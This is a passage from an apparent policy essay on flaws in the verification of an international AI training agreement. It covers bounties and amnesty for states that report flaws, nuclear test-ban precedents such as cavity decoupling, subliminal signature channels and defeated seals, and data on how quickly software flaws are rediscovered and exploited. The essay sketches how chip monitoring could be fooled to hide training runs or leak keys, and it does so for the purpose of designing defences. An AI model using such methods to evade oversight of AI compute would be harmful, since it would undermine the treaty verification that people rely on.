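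Even large bounties would be cheap compared with the harm they could prevent. A bounty of $10 million would cost about as much as pausing four million chips for three hours. But a government could easily offer a finder more than $10 million for a way to hide training runs. A higher bounty would attract more people to search for flaws, and some of them would sell what they found to the highest bidder.

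Bounties can also encourage people to create flaws. An engineer who helps design a monitoring device could leave a mistake in it and have a friend report it. The body could refuse to pay anyone connected with the designers, though it would not always discover the connection. It would also receive many worthless reports, especially now that AI systems can search for flaws, so it should pay only for attacks that finders can demonstrate.

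### What could reward a state

A bounty of $10 million would mean little to a government spending billions on AI. Compensation for what it loses by reporting would matter more. The pause in the sample timetable would cost A's 10,000-chip data centre about half a million dollars in lost chip value, but replacing the chips would cost $300 million. The parties could set up a fund to replace chips that a reported flaw makes unusable, with each party contributing in proportion to the number of chips it owns. A and B would then share the cost of replacing either one's chips.

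The parties are unlikely to set aside enough money to replace every affected chip. They could start by paying for tests and replacement monitoring devices, which should cost much less. They could also put the reporting state near the front of the queue for repaired chips, although this would reveal who made the report.

Public credit has the same drawback, but some states might want it. A government that B suspects of cheating could gain from a record of honest reports. The body could let each finder choose whether to be named. Credit should depend on how much damage a flaw could have done, because states might otherwise build their records by reporting minor flaws.

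The parties could also reward a state that reports a flaw by reducing its share of the inspectors' costs. They should not reward it with fewer inspections, because a flaw that allows false passes is a reason to inspect more. A larger training allowance would be an even worse reward, since the agreement exists to limit training.

Payments for findings would favour states whose companies design the equipment. If an American company designed the chips, the US government could learn of flaws from the company's engineers and collect the reward, while China would have to search without their help. The US government might even tell the company to leave a flaw in place so that it could claim a reward later. Paying for tests in a joint laboratory instead would avoid most of this problem.

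### An amnesty for a state that has exploited a flaw

Suppose state A has used a false pass to hide a training run and now wants to confess. The American cartel rules deny amnesty to a company that clearly led or originated the offence. An AI agreement could not copy this exclusion, because a state that cheats alone is always the originator. It could instead deny amnesty to states that planted the flaw.

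The parties could offer different terms according to what A had done:

| What A has done | What A must do | What the parties forgive | When the offer closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent false certificates by mistake | Report the error and correct the records | The false certificates | Ten days after A noticed the error or should have noticed it |
| Hoarded a flaw | Reveal the flaw and the date when A learned of it | The late report | When anyone else reports the flaw |
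| Used a flaw to hide a run or copy data | Reveal the flaw, every use of it and everything gained from it | Further penalties for the uses that A reveals | When anyone else reports the flaw or the body obtains evidence of its use |

A state that had used a flaw would also have to give up what it gained. It would delete the forbidden model and any copied data, and let inspectors question the engineers who took part. But inspectors could never be sure that the state had kept no copy, and the engineers would remember what they had learned. The state also could not give back a lead in AI research the way a cartel can repay its victims in money.

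A could compensate the others by switching off chips, which inspectors can check far more easily than the deletion of a file. If A had to leave its 10,000 chips idle for ten times as long as the hidden run took, it would lose nearly 12 days of computing.

A might need weeks to assemble a complete account, especially if several agencies had used the flaw. The agreement could give A something like the American marker. A would reveal the flaw on the first day, so that the body could warn everyone, and would then have 30 days to list every time it had used the flaw. The body could compare the list with its copies of old certificates and with records of power consumption. If the body later found a use that A had left out, A would lose the amnesty for everything.

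When the agreement began, intelligence services would probably already know of flaws in the chips, because the parties would be relying on commercial products that had been on sale for years. The agreement could offer states payment for disclosing these flaws in the first 90 days, without requiring them to say how they had used the flaws before it began. This would not excuse any breach, since no state could have broken the agreement before it existed.

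All of these terms work only if B keeps its word after it learns what A did. A company that confesses to joining a cartel deals with a single authority that has a long record of granting leniency. But A would have to trust its main rival, whose politicians might demand revenge. The travel bans of 2021 are a discouraging precedent. The parties could discourage B from breaking its promise by writing the terms into the agreement and letting the technical body, where no government has a majority, decide whether a confession qualifies.

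### Cheating first and confessing later

Critics could object that an amnesty invites states to cheat and confess only when they are about to be found out. Research on cartels gives them some support. According to Borrell and colleagues, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo warned in 2004 that leniency could encourage cartels if it lowered the fines they expected to pay. In some laboratory experiments, leniency reduced the number of cartels, but those that still formed charged higher prices. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, add that authorities can use generous terms to win many convictions while weakening deterrence.

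A rough calculation shows how far the objection applies to states. Suppose a hidden run is worth 100 to A, and that A would lose 300 if B exposed it. A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the run will become risky to hide, perhaps because an official defects. If that happens, the chance that B exposes the run is 50 per cent; otherwise it is 5 per cent.

With no amnesty, A expects to gain 85 if hiding stays easy (100 − 0.05 × 300) and to lose 50 if it becomes risky (100 − 0.5 × 300). On average it gains 40, so it cheats. If an amnesty forgave everything and let A keep the model, A could confess the day after the run and raise its gain to 100, so the critics would be right about that kind of amnesty.

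Now suppose A has to delete the model and switch off chips. If it confesses, it keeps knowledge worth 30 but loses 50 from these penalties, a net loss of 20. A will not cheat just to confess, but if hiding becomes risky, it will confess and lose 20 rather than stay silent and lose 50 on average. This option raises its expected gain from cheating from 40 to 50, so the objection still applies to a strict amnesty, though much less strongly. In return, the parties learn about the flaw in one case out of three, compared with perhaps one in five without the amnesty.

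Harsher terms would not remove the trade-off. If A lost more than 50 by confessing, no state would cheat because of the amnesty, but none would use it either. Whether the extra confessions are worth the extra cheating depends on how many states would cheat only because of the amnesty. In this example A would have cheated anyway, so the parties gain, but the amnesty might lead a state that was barely deterred to cheat.

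The parties could limit the damage by offering each state only one amnesty for deliberate use in, say, ten years. Experience with repeat offenders under the EU's leniency programme suggests that they should. In the working paper *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism*, Marvao (2016) found that the first companies to report or cooperate receive generous reductions in their fines. Repeat offenders received substantially larger reductions, which is some evidence that companies learn to "play the leniency game".

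States could also confess to one offence to protect another. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) showed that companies may have an incentive to form "sacrificial" cartels in less valuable products and confess to them, which makes convictions less likely in their more valuable products. A could likewise admit to using a flaw in a monitoring device while continuing to exploit one in the chips. The body should therefore treat a confession as a reason to inspect the rest of A's equipment more closely.

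### Protection for individual researchers

An agreement between governments does not by itself protect a university researcher who finds a flaw in attestation. The researcher's own government might prosecute them for breaking into a protected chip, classify their results or pressure their employer. The researcher may have done nothing wrong, so they need legal protection more than amnesty.

Each party could promise to pass a law that protects anyone who looks for flaws responsibly. To qualify, researchers would have to work on their own equipment or on test devices from the technical body, take nobody else's data, and report a flaw to the body within ten days of confirming it. They could not sell the method, or publish it before the agreed date. In return, no party could prosecute them, and manufacturers could not sue them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need to exempt this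 work from its restrictions on research.

The aviation programme withdraws its protection from anyone who reports a crime they committed. That exclusion would be dangerous here, because state A could make it a crime to reveal flaws in its chips to foreigners. The agreement itself should therefore list the acts that forfeit protection, such as stealing data from a working data centre or selling a flaw.

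Researchers should also be able to report flaws directly to the technical body without telling their employer or government first. The body could pay them a bounty. It could also return the part of the report that identifies them, as NASA does with pilots, and give them a secret code so that they can still answer questions and collect the bounty later without being named.

Some people who come forward will have taken part in wrongdoing, such as a company engineer who helped to build a method of cheating before deciding to report it. The US Department of Justice offers leniency to individuals separately from their employers, provided that they report before an investigation begins and did not lead the offence. An AI agreement could do the same, so that the engineer could qualify even if the company and its government stayed silent. This would also put pressure on A to report first, because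 the amnesty offered to A would end once the engineer's report arrived.

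## What states did when they found flaws in arms control verification

The proposals for duties, secrecy, staged disclosure and amnesty all rest on assumptions about what a state does when it finds a flaw. Those assumptions can be compared with a few cases from the history of nuclear arms control. In the best documented case, American scientists worked out how to hide a nuclear explosion and explained the method to the Soviet Union while the two governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests.

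### The Geneva network and its first flaw

In July and August 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to decide whether they could detect violations of a test ban. Underground explosions were the hardest problem, because often the only sign of one is a tremor in the ground, and earthquakes cause similar tremors. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) explains that the scientists had measurements from only one underground test, an American explosion in September 1957 with the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons). They nevertheless agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring posts would work.

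The Geneva scientists had expected that the network would be unable to distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from explosions of five kilotons or more. Data from further American tests that October raised the estimate to 1,500, according to Jacobson and Stein (1966) in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, though a panel of experts later calculated that better use of existing technology could reduce it to 300.

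Some American officials wanted to keep the new data out of the negotiations because the Soviet Union might accuse the United States of duplicity. President Eisenhower, however, thought the government had to tell the other states what its scientists had learned. American negotiators presented the data in early January 1959, about six weeks after the first results became available. The disclosure may have encouraged anyone who hoped to cheat, but it did not reveal a new way to do so.

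### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Disclosing the second flaw did reveal a method of evasion. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, distrusted the Soviet Union and opposed a test ban. After the Geneva conference, he asked scientists at Livermore and RAND to look for ways to evade the network. They considered exploding a bomb inside a porous container like an eggshell, or an expandable one like a lung, but neither idea seemed practical.

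Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then reconsidered the idea of exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which the Geneva conference had dismissed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, had told the conference that a cavity would not muffle the tremor. Latter found that Bethe's calculation did not apply if the cavity was large enough.

When a bomb explodes with rock packed tightly around it, it crushes the nearby rock and pushes it permanently outward, which sends strong waves through the ground. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out and presses less hard on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the rock gives slightly and springs back, and the waves are much weaker, an effect scientists call decoupling.

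In July 1959 the physicist Robert Bacher told senior officials that hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would require a cavity of about a million cubic metres, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. A sphere of that volume is 124 metres across. By a rough calculation, the explosion would raise the average pressure inside to between 80 and 165 atmospheres. A kilometre of rock overhead exerts a pressure of about 240 atmospheres, so the walls could plausibly hold.

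Latter's theory suggested that a cavity could weaken the tremor by a factor of up to 300. If wave size is proportional to explosion size, as the American scientists assumed, a 10-kiloton test muffled this much would look like an ordinary 33-ton explosion. The network's designers had claimed that it could identify only explosions of five kilotons or more, so the muffled test would produce a false pass.

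A cavity for 10 kilotons would cost $2 million to $4 million to dig, which either government could easily afford. Barth points out that a factor of 300 could in theory hide an explosion of about 300 kilotons, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Scaling up Bacher's estimate gives a cavity nearly 390 metres across for such a test, and Bacher considered cavities for anything above 10 kilotons extremely speculative.

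Bacher also described a possible remedy, a network of unmanned seismic stations 150 to 170 kilometres apart that could identify explosions down to about 50 tons. The network would identify a 10-kiloton test if the cavity weakened the tremor by a factor of ten, might just identify it at a factor of 200, and would miss it at 300. But covering the Soviet Union would have taken roughly 800 to 1,000 stations, and the Soviet negotiator had told John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that the Soviets could never accept so many.

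### Ten months of secrecy

Latter presented the theory to the president's science advisers, including Bethe, in January 1959. They accepted almost at once that it was sound in general terms. The government had told the Soviet Union about the earthquake data, but it did not do the same with the theory. At first only the scientists involved knew about it. Latter's paper began to circulate within the government on 30 March and was declassified on 20 October. According to Jacobson and Stein, one reason for the delay was the fear that the Soviet Union would learn how to evade the network if the paper was published.

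The secrecy also prevented politicians and scientists who were mainly worried about cavities from mentioning them in the American debate. They argued from the earthquake data instead, so supporters of a ban had no chance to answer their opponents' main objection. An embargo on disclosing a flaw in AI chips could have the same effect on a parliament deciding whether to approve an agreement.

British and American scientists drafted a joint report on the "Large Hole" theory in early September, according to a list of documents in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The Soviet delegation first heard the theory about three months later.

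American officials had been planning to disclose the flaw since at least July. They thought it might force the United States to give up on a complete test ban, and they wanted other countries to believe that this was the real reason. Their draft plan, attached to a second U.S. State Department record of the same group's meetings, concluded that a change of position would be plausible only if the government explained the technical problem, and Latter's theory in particular. Bacher would first offer to brief Soviet scientists in Geneva or Moscow. If they refused, he would present the full analysis to the conference. The United States would also offer to hold no underground weapons tests while the two countries studied the problem together, to show that it was not looking for a pretext to resume testing.

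James Killian, Eisenhower's former science adviser, wanted to go further. In *Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky*, he proposed complete disclosure followed by an agreement to test the theory with nuclear explosions, because he thought nothing less would convince anyone. If the Soviet Union accepted, both sides would learn how serious the flaw was, and if it refused, the United States would look better to the rest of the world.

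The United States disclosed the flaw mostly out of self-interest. It expected to gain more by explaining the flaw than by keeping it secret, because it wanted either a better network or a respectable reason to accept a smaller treaty. It is less clear what the same officials would have done if a complete ban had already been in force and they had wanted to keep testing.

### The Soviet response

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that technical talks opened in Geneva on 25 November 1959, after the United States had pressed for them since January. Bethe and Latter explained the cavity theory in the second week. Jacobson and Stein think Bethe was a useful choice because everyone knew he wanted a test ban. Bethe had to admit that the 1958 calculations had been wrong, and later recalled feeling "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied that the Soviet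 Union might cheat on a huge scale.

Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, first questioned whether the agenda allowed the subject. He then asked Latter, who had written a book with Teller arguing against a test ban, whether he had come to help end testing or to prevent that. Two other Soviet scientists disputed the physics. Konstantin Goubkin concluded that a cavity would barely change the tremor, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that the cavity might even strengthen it.

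Historians differ on how the argument ended. According to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet scientists eventually accepted Latter's calculations but said nobody had shown the method would work in practice. Barth writes that they rejected the theory as speculation. In either case, they did not agree that the network needed to change.

Their demand for proof was fair. The Atomic Energy Commission had expected to finish its first experiments with chemical explosives by the beginning of September, but it did not fire the first charge until 17 December, the day before the talks recessed. The only available results came from British experiments with small charges of TNT, and they tended to support the theory.

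Soviet suspicion of American motives was also understandable, because many Americans shared it. Another U.S. State Department memorandum records a meeting at which a participant told the secretary of state that people at home saw the emphasis on underground tests as a device for getting out of the negotiations. After the talks, the physicist Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, advised McCone that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to the State Department's summary of his telegram. But whether the theory was correct did not depend on anyone's motives, and Bethe had accepted it while still hoping for a ban.

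The two delegations also disagreed about evidence that was much easier to check. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet scientists used mostly the same measurements but left out some they considered unreliable, and estimated 3,000. In the dispute over the American seismographs, no scientist on either side departed from their own delegation's position.

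That dispute arose partly because the Russian and English versions of the 1958 report described the recommended seismograph differently. The Soviet scientists rejected the new American data because the instruments did not match the Russian description. The Americans built a seismograph to that description and set it up in Oklahoma next to one of their own. Within eight hours, a small earthquake showed that the Soviet version was considerably worse at detecting the first movement of the ground. The Soviet scientists still considered the American data irrelevant. A technical body that reproduced an attack on AI chips could meet the same resistance from a government that did not want to hear the result.

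The American delegation also knew of a third weakness. Studies for the Livermore laboratory suggested that inspectors who visited the site of a suspected underground test would have little chance of finding radioactive debris. The delegation was free to withhold this but chose to mention it without stressing it, and the director of the studies briefed Fedorov in private. None of the formal reports of the talks refers to it. Whoever finds a flaw can therefore meet a duty to disclose it and still influence how much attention it receives.

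The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, and Barth attributes this to the failure to agree on how to detect small ones. The earthquake data and the cavity theory both contributed to that failure, and no source separates their effects. An AI agreement could cover less for a similar reason. For example, if a flaw made short training runs impossible to check, the parties might limit only long ones.

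### Testing the theory

The experiments with chemical explosives took place in salt mines because salt is uniform and easy to dig. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* describes a series near Winnfield, Louisiana. The experimenters set off charges of 20 pounds to a ton in cavities with a radius of 6 or 15 feet, and compared each one with an equal charge packed tightly in the salt. The theory predicted that the cavities would weaken the seismic waves by a factor of 130. The experiment confirmed that decoupling occurs.

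In the mid-1960s the United States tried the method with a nuclear device. An earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion, called Salmon, had left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres in a Mississippi salt dome. More than two years later, in a test called Sterling, the United States exploded a 0.38-kiloton device inside that cavity. The experimenters wanted to gather information on decoupling, and they also fired a chemical explosive in a nearby drill hole for comparison (Borcherdt, Healy and colleagues, 1967, *Seismic Measurements of Explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi*). In proportion to the explosion, the cavity was only about half as large as Bacher had thought necessary in 1959.

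Scientists were still correcting the results decades later. The first analysis found that one important frequency in Sterling's signal was only a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* (1987) attributed this to background noise that the original analysts had not properly allowed for. The Soviet Union later also tested explosions in cavities, and *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* draws on both countries' work.

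The parties to an AI agreement could test most flaws much faster, since an engineer can attack a chip in a laboratory. Some flaws would still be hard to measure. For instance, the parties might need a trial in a full-sized data centre to test a claim that a state could hide a training run among ordinary commercial work, and they would have to decide what to do in the meantime.

### A hidden channel in a missile count

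In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, and therefore where to aim, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). Every message in the count needed a digital signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, realised that such a signature could also leak information by carrying a hidden message.

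Suppose a Soviet-built device in each silo reports either "missile" or "empty" and adds a 30-bit tag that serves as the signature. There are about a billion possible tags. If nobody has rigged the system, only one tag is valid for each message, so a forger who guesses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

The device's designers could secretly make 1,024 tags valid for each message and number them from 0 to 1,023. If a device works out that it is in silo 417, it reports "missile" and attaches tag number 417. American inspectors see a correct message followed by a tag that looks random. Moscow checks that the tag is valid, looks up its number and learns which silo holds a missile.

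The hidden message makes forgery easier. With 1,024 valid tags, a forger's chance of guessing one rises to about one in a million. Sending 10 bits in secret therefore uses up 10 of the device's 30 bits of protection against forgery. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons states the general rule that a signature with *r* bits of protection can carry *l* hidden bits, where *l* is less than *r*, and keeps *r* − *l* bits of protection. Simmons also showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the signature.

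Ten bits per message was enough to identify any one of 1,000 silos. A monitoring device that state B supplied for state A's data centre could leak information in the same way. B could not copy a one-terabyte AI model like this, because it would take 800 billion certificates at ten bits each. But if B had already stolen an encrypted copy, the device could send the 256-bit key in 26 certificates.

One defence would be to make B reveal the device's secret key after each reporting period and use a new key for the next. A could then recompute every tag and check that the device had attached the only valid one. A would learn of a leak only after it had happened, but B would know that A would find out.

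The NSA knew about Simmons's discovery. It assumed that the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, according to ScienceBlogs (2018). During the 1980s, Simmons published the general idea in papers for other cryptographers, which anyone in the Soviet Union could have read. His history of the discovery, including the story of the missile count, appeared in a 1996 book.

The mathematics is sound, but Simmons's history of the discovery is less certain. He wrote it about 20 years later and based some of its illustrations on old notes he no longer understood. Writers often connect the scheme with SALT II, a US–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear weapons, but a ScienceBlogs reader who seemed to know the missiles of the period doubted that Simmons had the background right.

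Even so, the case fits what one would expect of a leak. The hidden channel threatened American missiles, so the United States had an immediate reason to deal with it, and could do so without Soviet help by changing the scheme or refusing to adopt it.

### Seals that anyone could open

Inspectors put seals on containers, doors and cameras to tell whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. If someone can open a seal and close it again without leaving a trace, inspectors will wrongly conclude that nothing was opened.

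Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that tried to defeat seals. Johnston and Garcia reported on 94 of them in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. The total later reached 244, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*. The seals ranged from simple mechanical devices to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half had critical uses, and about 19 per cent (some 46 seals) played a part in nuclear safeguards.

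Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, concluded that most seals then in use appeared highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, though better designs or better ways of using them could change this. The team measured how quickly one well-practised person could defeat each seal using only low-tech methods. A state with a well-equipped laboratory could presumably do at least as well.

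Much as in staged disclosure, the team told the public that the seals were weak but did not freely share the methods of attack. It invited manufacturers and users to get in touch. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that the IAEA and the US departments of Defense and Energy had asked the team to consult for them. The laboratory also pointed out that a security programme does not fail just because someone can defeat one of its seals.

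It is hard to tell how much the owners of the seals changed. Members of the team proposed cheap improvements at an IAEA symposium in Vienna in 1997. Eight years later, in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues were still calling for better seals and for tests by people who think like attackers. That suggests slow progress, although researchers who specialise in a problem rarely say it has been solved.

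In September 2006 Johnston went to Moscow to explain to a joint American and Russian working group how to look for weaknesses in seals. His talk, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, is a modest precedent for the joint testing that an AI agreement might use. Both countries needed seals they could trust, and seals are cheap to replace. Engineers from states A and B would find it harder to be as open about a flaw in chips worth billions of dollars.

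### Why successful hoarding leaves little trace

In all three cases the Americans had their own reasons to tell someone what they had found. The cavity theory helped their government justify a smaller treaty, the hidden channel endangered their missiles, and they themselves relied on the seals. None of the cases involved a finder who wanted to exploit a false pass in equipment that a treaty already depended on.

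A government that dislikes a proposed treaty can use a flaw in its verification as an argument against signing, but once the treaty is in force, a government can use the same flaw to cheat. Teller searched for ways around the Geneva network because he opposed a ban, and his search helped everyone who wanted to know whether the network would work. States negotiating an AI agreement should therefore find as many flaws as they can before they sign, and invite the agreement's opponents to look for them.

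The United States kept the cavity theory from the Soviet Union for ten months, which is the closest any of these cases comes to hoarding. But there is no sign that it was saving the flaw for later use. It had suspended its own nuclear tests, and by July it was planning to explain the theory.

If a state kept a flaw in treaty equipment secret for its own use, the historical record might never show it. The other parties would have nothing to discover if the state never used the flaw, and their records would show that it had complied if it used the flaw successfully. Even after the treaty ended, the state would have a reason to stay silent, because an admission would make other governments less willing to trust it in the next negotiation. Governments keep some flaws in ordinary software secret for their intelligence services, so they might do the same with treaty equipment.

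The record is also one-sided because all three cases come from the United States, which has declassified many of its papers from 1959 and lets its weapons laboratories publish some of their research. The cases reveal little about what Soviet scientists found in the same years or did with their findings.

A simple calculation shows how misleading such a record can be. Suppose states find 20 flaws in treaty equipment, every flaw they disclose becomes public, and one in ten of those they keep secret eventually comes to light. If states disclose 15 of the 20, about 97 per cent of the publicly known cases will be disclosures. If they disclose only five, about 77 per cent still will be. A historian who picked three known cases at random would find three disclosures about 91 per cent of the time if states had disclosed 15 flaws, and 46 per cent of the time if they had disclosed five. If the historian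 initially thought the two situations equally likely, finding three disclosures would raise the probability that states had disclosed 15 only to about two-thirds.

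## How long a flaw stays secret and how fast a disclosed one is used

The history of arms control cannot show how often states hoard flaws, but computer security has data on how soon somebody else finds a secret flaw and how soon attackers use a flaw after its disclosure.

The rate of rediscovery matters most to a state that wants to hoard flaws. A gains little by saving a secret flaw if B will probably rediscover it within a year, but secrecy is much safer if B will probably never find it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* applies this reasoning to the American vulnerabilities equities process, arguing that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. The speed of exploitation matters most to those who want to tell every party at once. Telling everyone before a repair exists does little harm if attackers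 need months to exploit a published flaw, but the case for waiting is stronger if they need only hours.

### A private collection of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws) from a private research group, dating from 2002 to 2016. They believed the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold, and they checked whether the public had since learned of each flaw.

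Across 127 exploits with usable dates, the flaws stayed secret for an estimated average of 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. The estimate comes from survival analysis, a method from medical research that allows for patients who are still alive when a study ends and, here, for flaws that are still secret. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted that it would stay secret for long, though a sample of 127 may be too small to reveal one.

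Ablon and Bogart also calculated that if a stockpile's owner cleared out the flaws that had become public once a year, the median share removed would be 5.76 per cent. At first this seems inconsistent with the average life of 6.9 years, which implies that a flaw has about a 13.5 per cent chance of becoming public each year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)). With an annual chance of 5.76 per cent, a flaw would last about 17 years on average.

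The stockpile figure describes a typical year and, unlike the survival analysis, includes flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. For a single flaw in a product that people still use and test, the higher figure is probably the better guide. At that rate, A has a 52 per cent chance of losing its secret within five years, compared with 26 per cent at the lower rate.

### Flaws that two people reported

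Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used companies' and projects' own records instead. They collected 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL library, and counted how often a second, independent party reported the same flaw before the fix became public.

More than one finder independently discovered 12.7 per cent of the flaws. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 per cent for Firefox, 21.9 per cent for Android and 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL, whose records are unreliable. For example, two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credits only one.

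An earlier version of the study, from July 2017, gave higher rates, reaching 19.6 per cent for 2016. Herr and colleagues lowered their estimates that October after checking the Chrome reports by hand. Google's testing software had generated some of the apparent duplicates, and others came from the same person reporting a flaw twice.

The two studies differ most over short periods:

| Period | Share of Ablon and Bogart's stockpile that became public (median) | Chrome flaws reported again | Android flaws reported again |
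|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0% | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Three months | 0.87% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| One year | 5.76% | 10.2% | 21.9% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of flaws each study covered. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that any two parties reported, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled group had hidden. That group may have looked for different flaws and searched by hand, whereas many public researchers run automatic tests that find the same mistakes. Researchers also follow one another's work, so some second reports may not be fully independent.

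The Chrome and Android figures are especially relevant to staged disclosure, because they cover the time before a repair is public. They suggest a 7 to 14 per cent chance that someone else would find a flaw during the 30-day embargo in the sample timetable.

Neither study could count states that rediscovered a flaw and kept quiet, which is the case A would worry about most, so both sets of figures are likely to be too low for A's purposes. According to Herr and colleagues, the Shadow Brokers leaked five serious flaws from the NSA's stolen tools, and somebody else had already discovered one of them. Five flaws are far too few to establish a rate.

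### What AI has changed

Both studies describe a time before AI systems searched for flaws on a large scale. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, to look for flaws in their own software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

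Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated most serious. They confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real flaws and that 62.4 per cent were of high or critical severity. One of these flaws, in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library used on billions of devices, let an attacker forge certificates. A similar flaw in the cryptography behind attestation could let a system pass a check it should fail.

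It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, one of the most heavily tested programs, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

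For a state that hoards flaws, the age of the new discoveries may matter more than their number. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws, reports that severe flaws at least ten years old are being found 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. In Ablon and Bogart's data, nearly a quarter of flaws could have stayed secret that long. A state can no longer assume that a flaw will stay hidden just because nobody found it in the past decade.

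Software maintainers also describe a sharp rise in rediscovery. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux operating system and says the Linux security list used to receive two or three reports a week and now receives five to ten a day. Tarreau says that every day the list now gets reports of the same flaw from different people, which had never happened before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* cites a warning in new Linux documentation that several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, saw independent groups report the same AI-discovered flaws during embargoes.

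Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux's development, concluded that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". According to Tom's Hardware, the project now wants researchers to treat them as public and send them straight to the relevant maintainers.

These accounts are good evidence of a change, but they do not give a rate. Nobody appears to have published a rate for 2026 comparable to those from 2017. The closest substitute comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public list of findings in September 2026. Maintainers had already repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic told them. Garrity counted 202 repaired flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. If the 18 are among them, someone else had dealt with 4 to 9 per cent of the repaired flaws first.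 Some of those repairs may have been accidental, and most of the listed flaws were still open, so the true rate could be quite different.

Many of the duplicate reports come from people using the same tools, which makes the discoveries less independent but does not make a secret any safer. If A finds a flaw with a model that B can also use, A should expect B to find it too. A better model might let A keep the secret longer. If A's models were seven months ahead, for instance, A might have about that long before B's models could find the same flaw, which would give A a reason to exploit the flaw quickly instead of saving it.

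### From disclosure to attack

Disclosure usually makes attacks more frequent at first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites Arora and colleagues (2006), who found this effect both when someone disclosed a flaw and when the maker released a patch.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a later study by Bilge and Dumitras, which used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Both sides of the argument can use this result, because silence let a few attackers work undisturbed for most of a year and disclosure brought in many more.

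Estimates of how quickly attacks begin vary widely. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* reports two earlier measurements, one by Householder and colleagues and one by Charrier and Weiner. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from the Zero Day Clock tracker, and The Decoder gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026.

| Measured by | Which flaws | Time after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
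| Householder and colleagues | 3,164 flaws with public exploit code | Median of 2 days until someone published the code, mean of 91 days |
| Charrier and Weiner | 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 | Average of 5 days until exploitation |
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, grouped by year of disclosure | Median of 771 days for 2018 and 0 days for 2025 and 2026 |
| VulnCheck | Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days, down from 120 |

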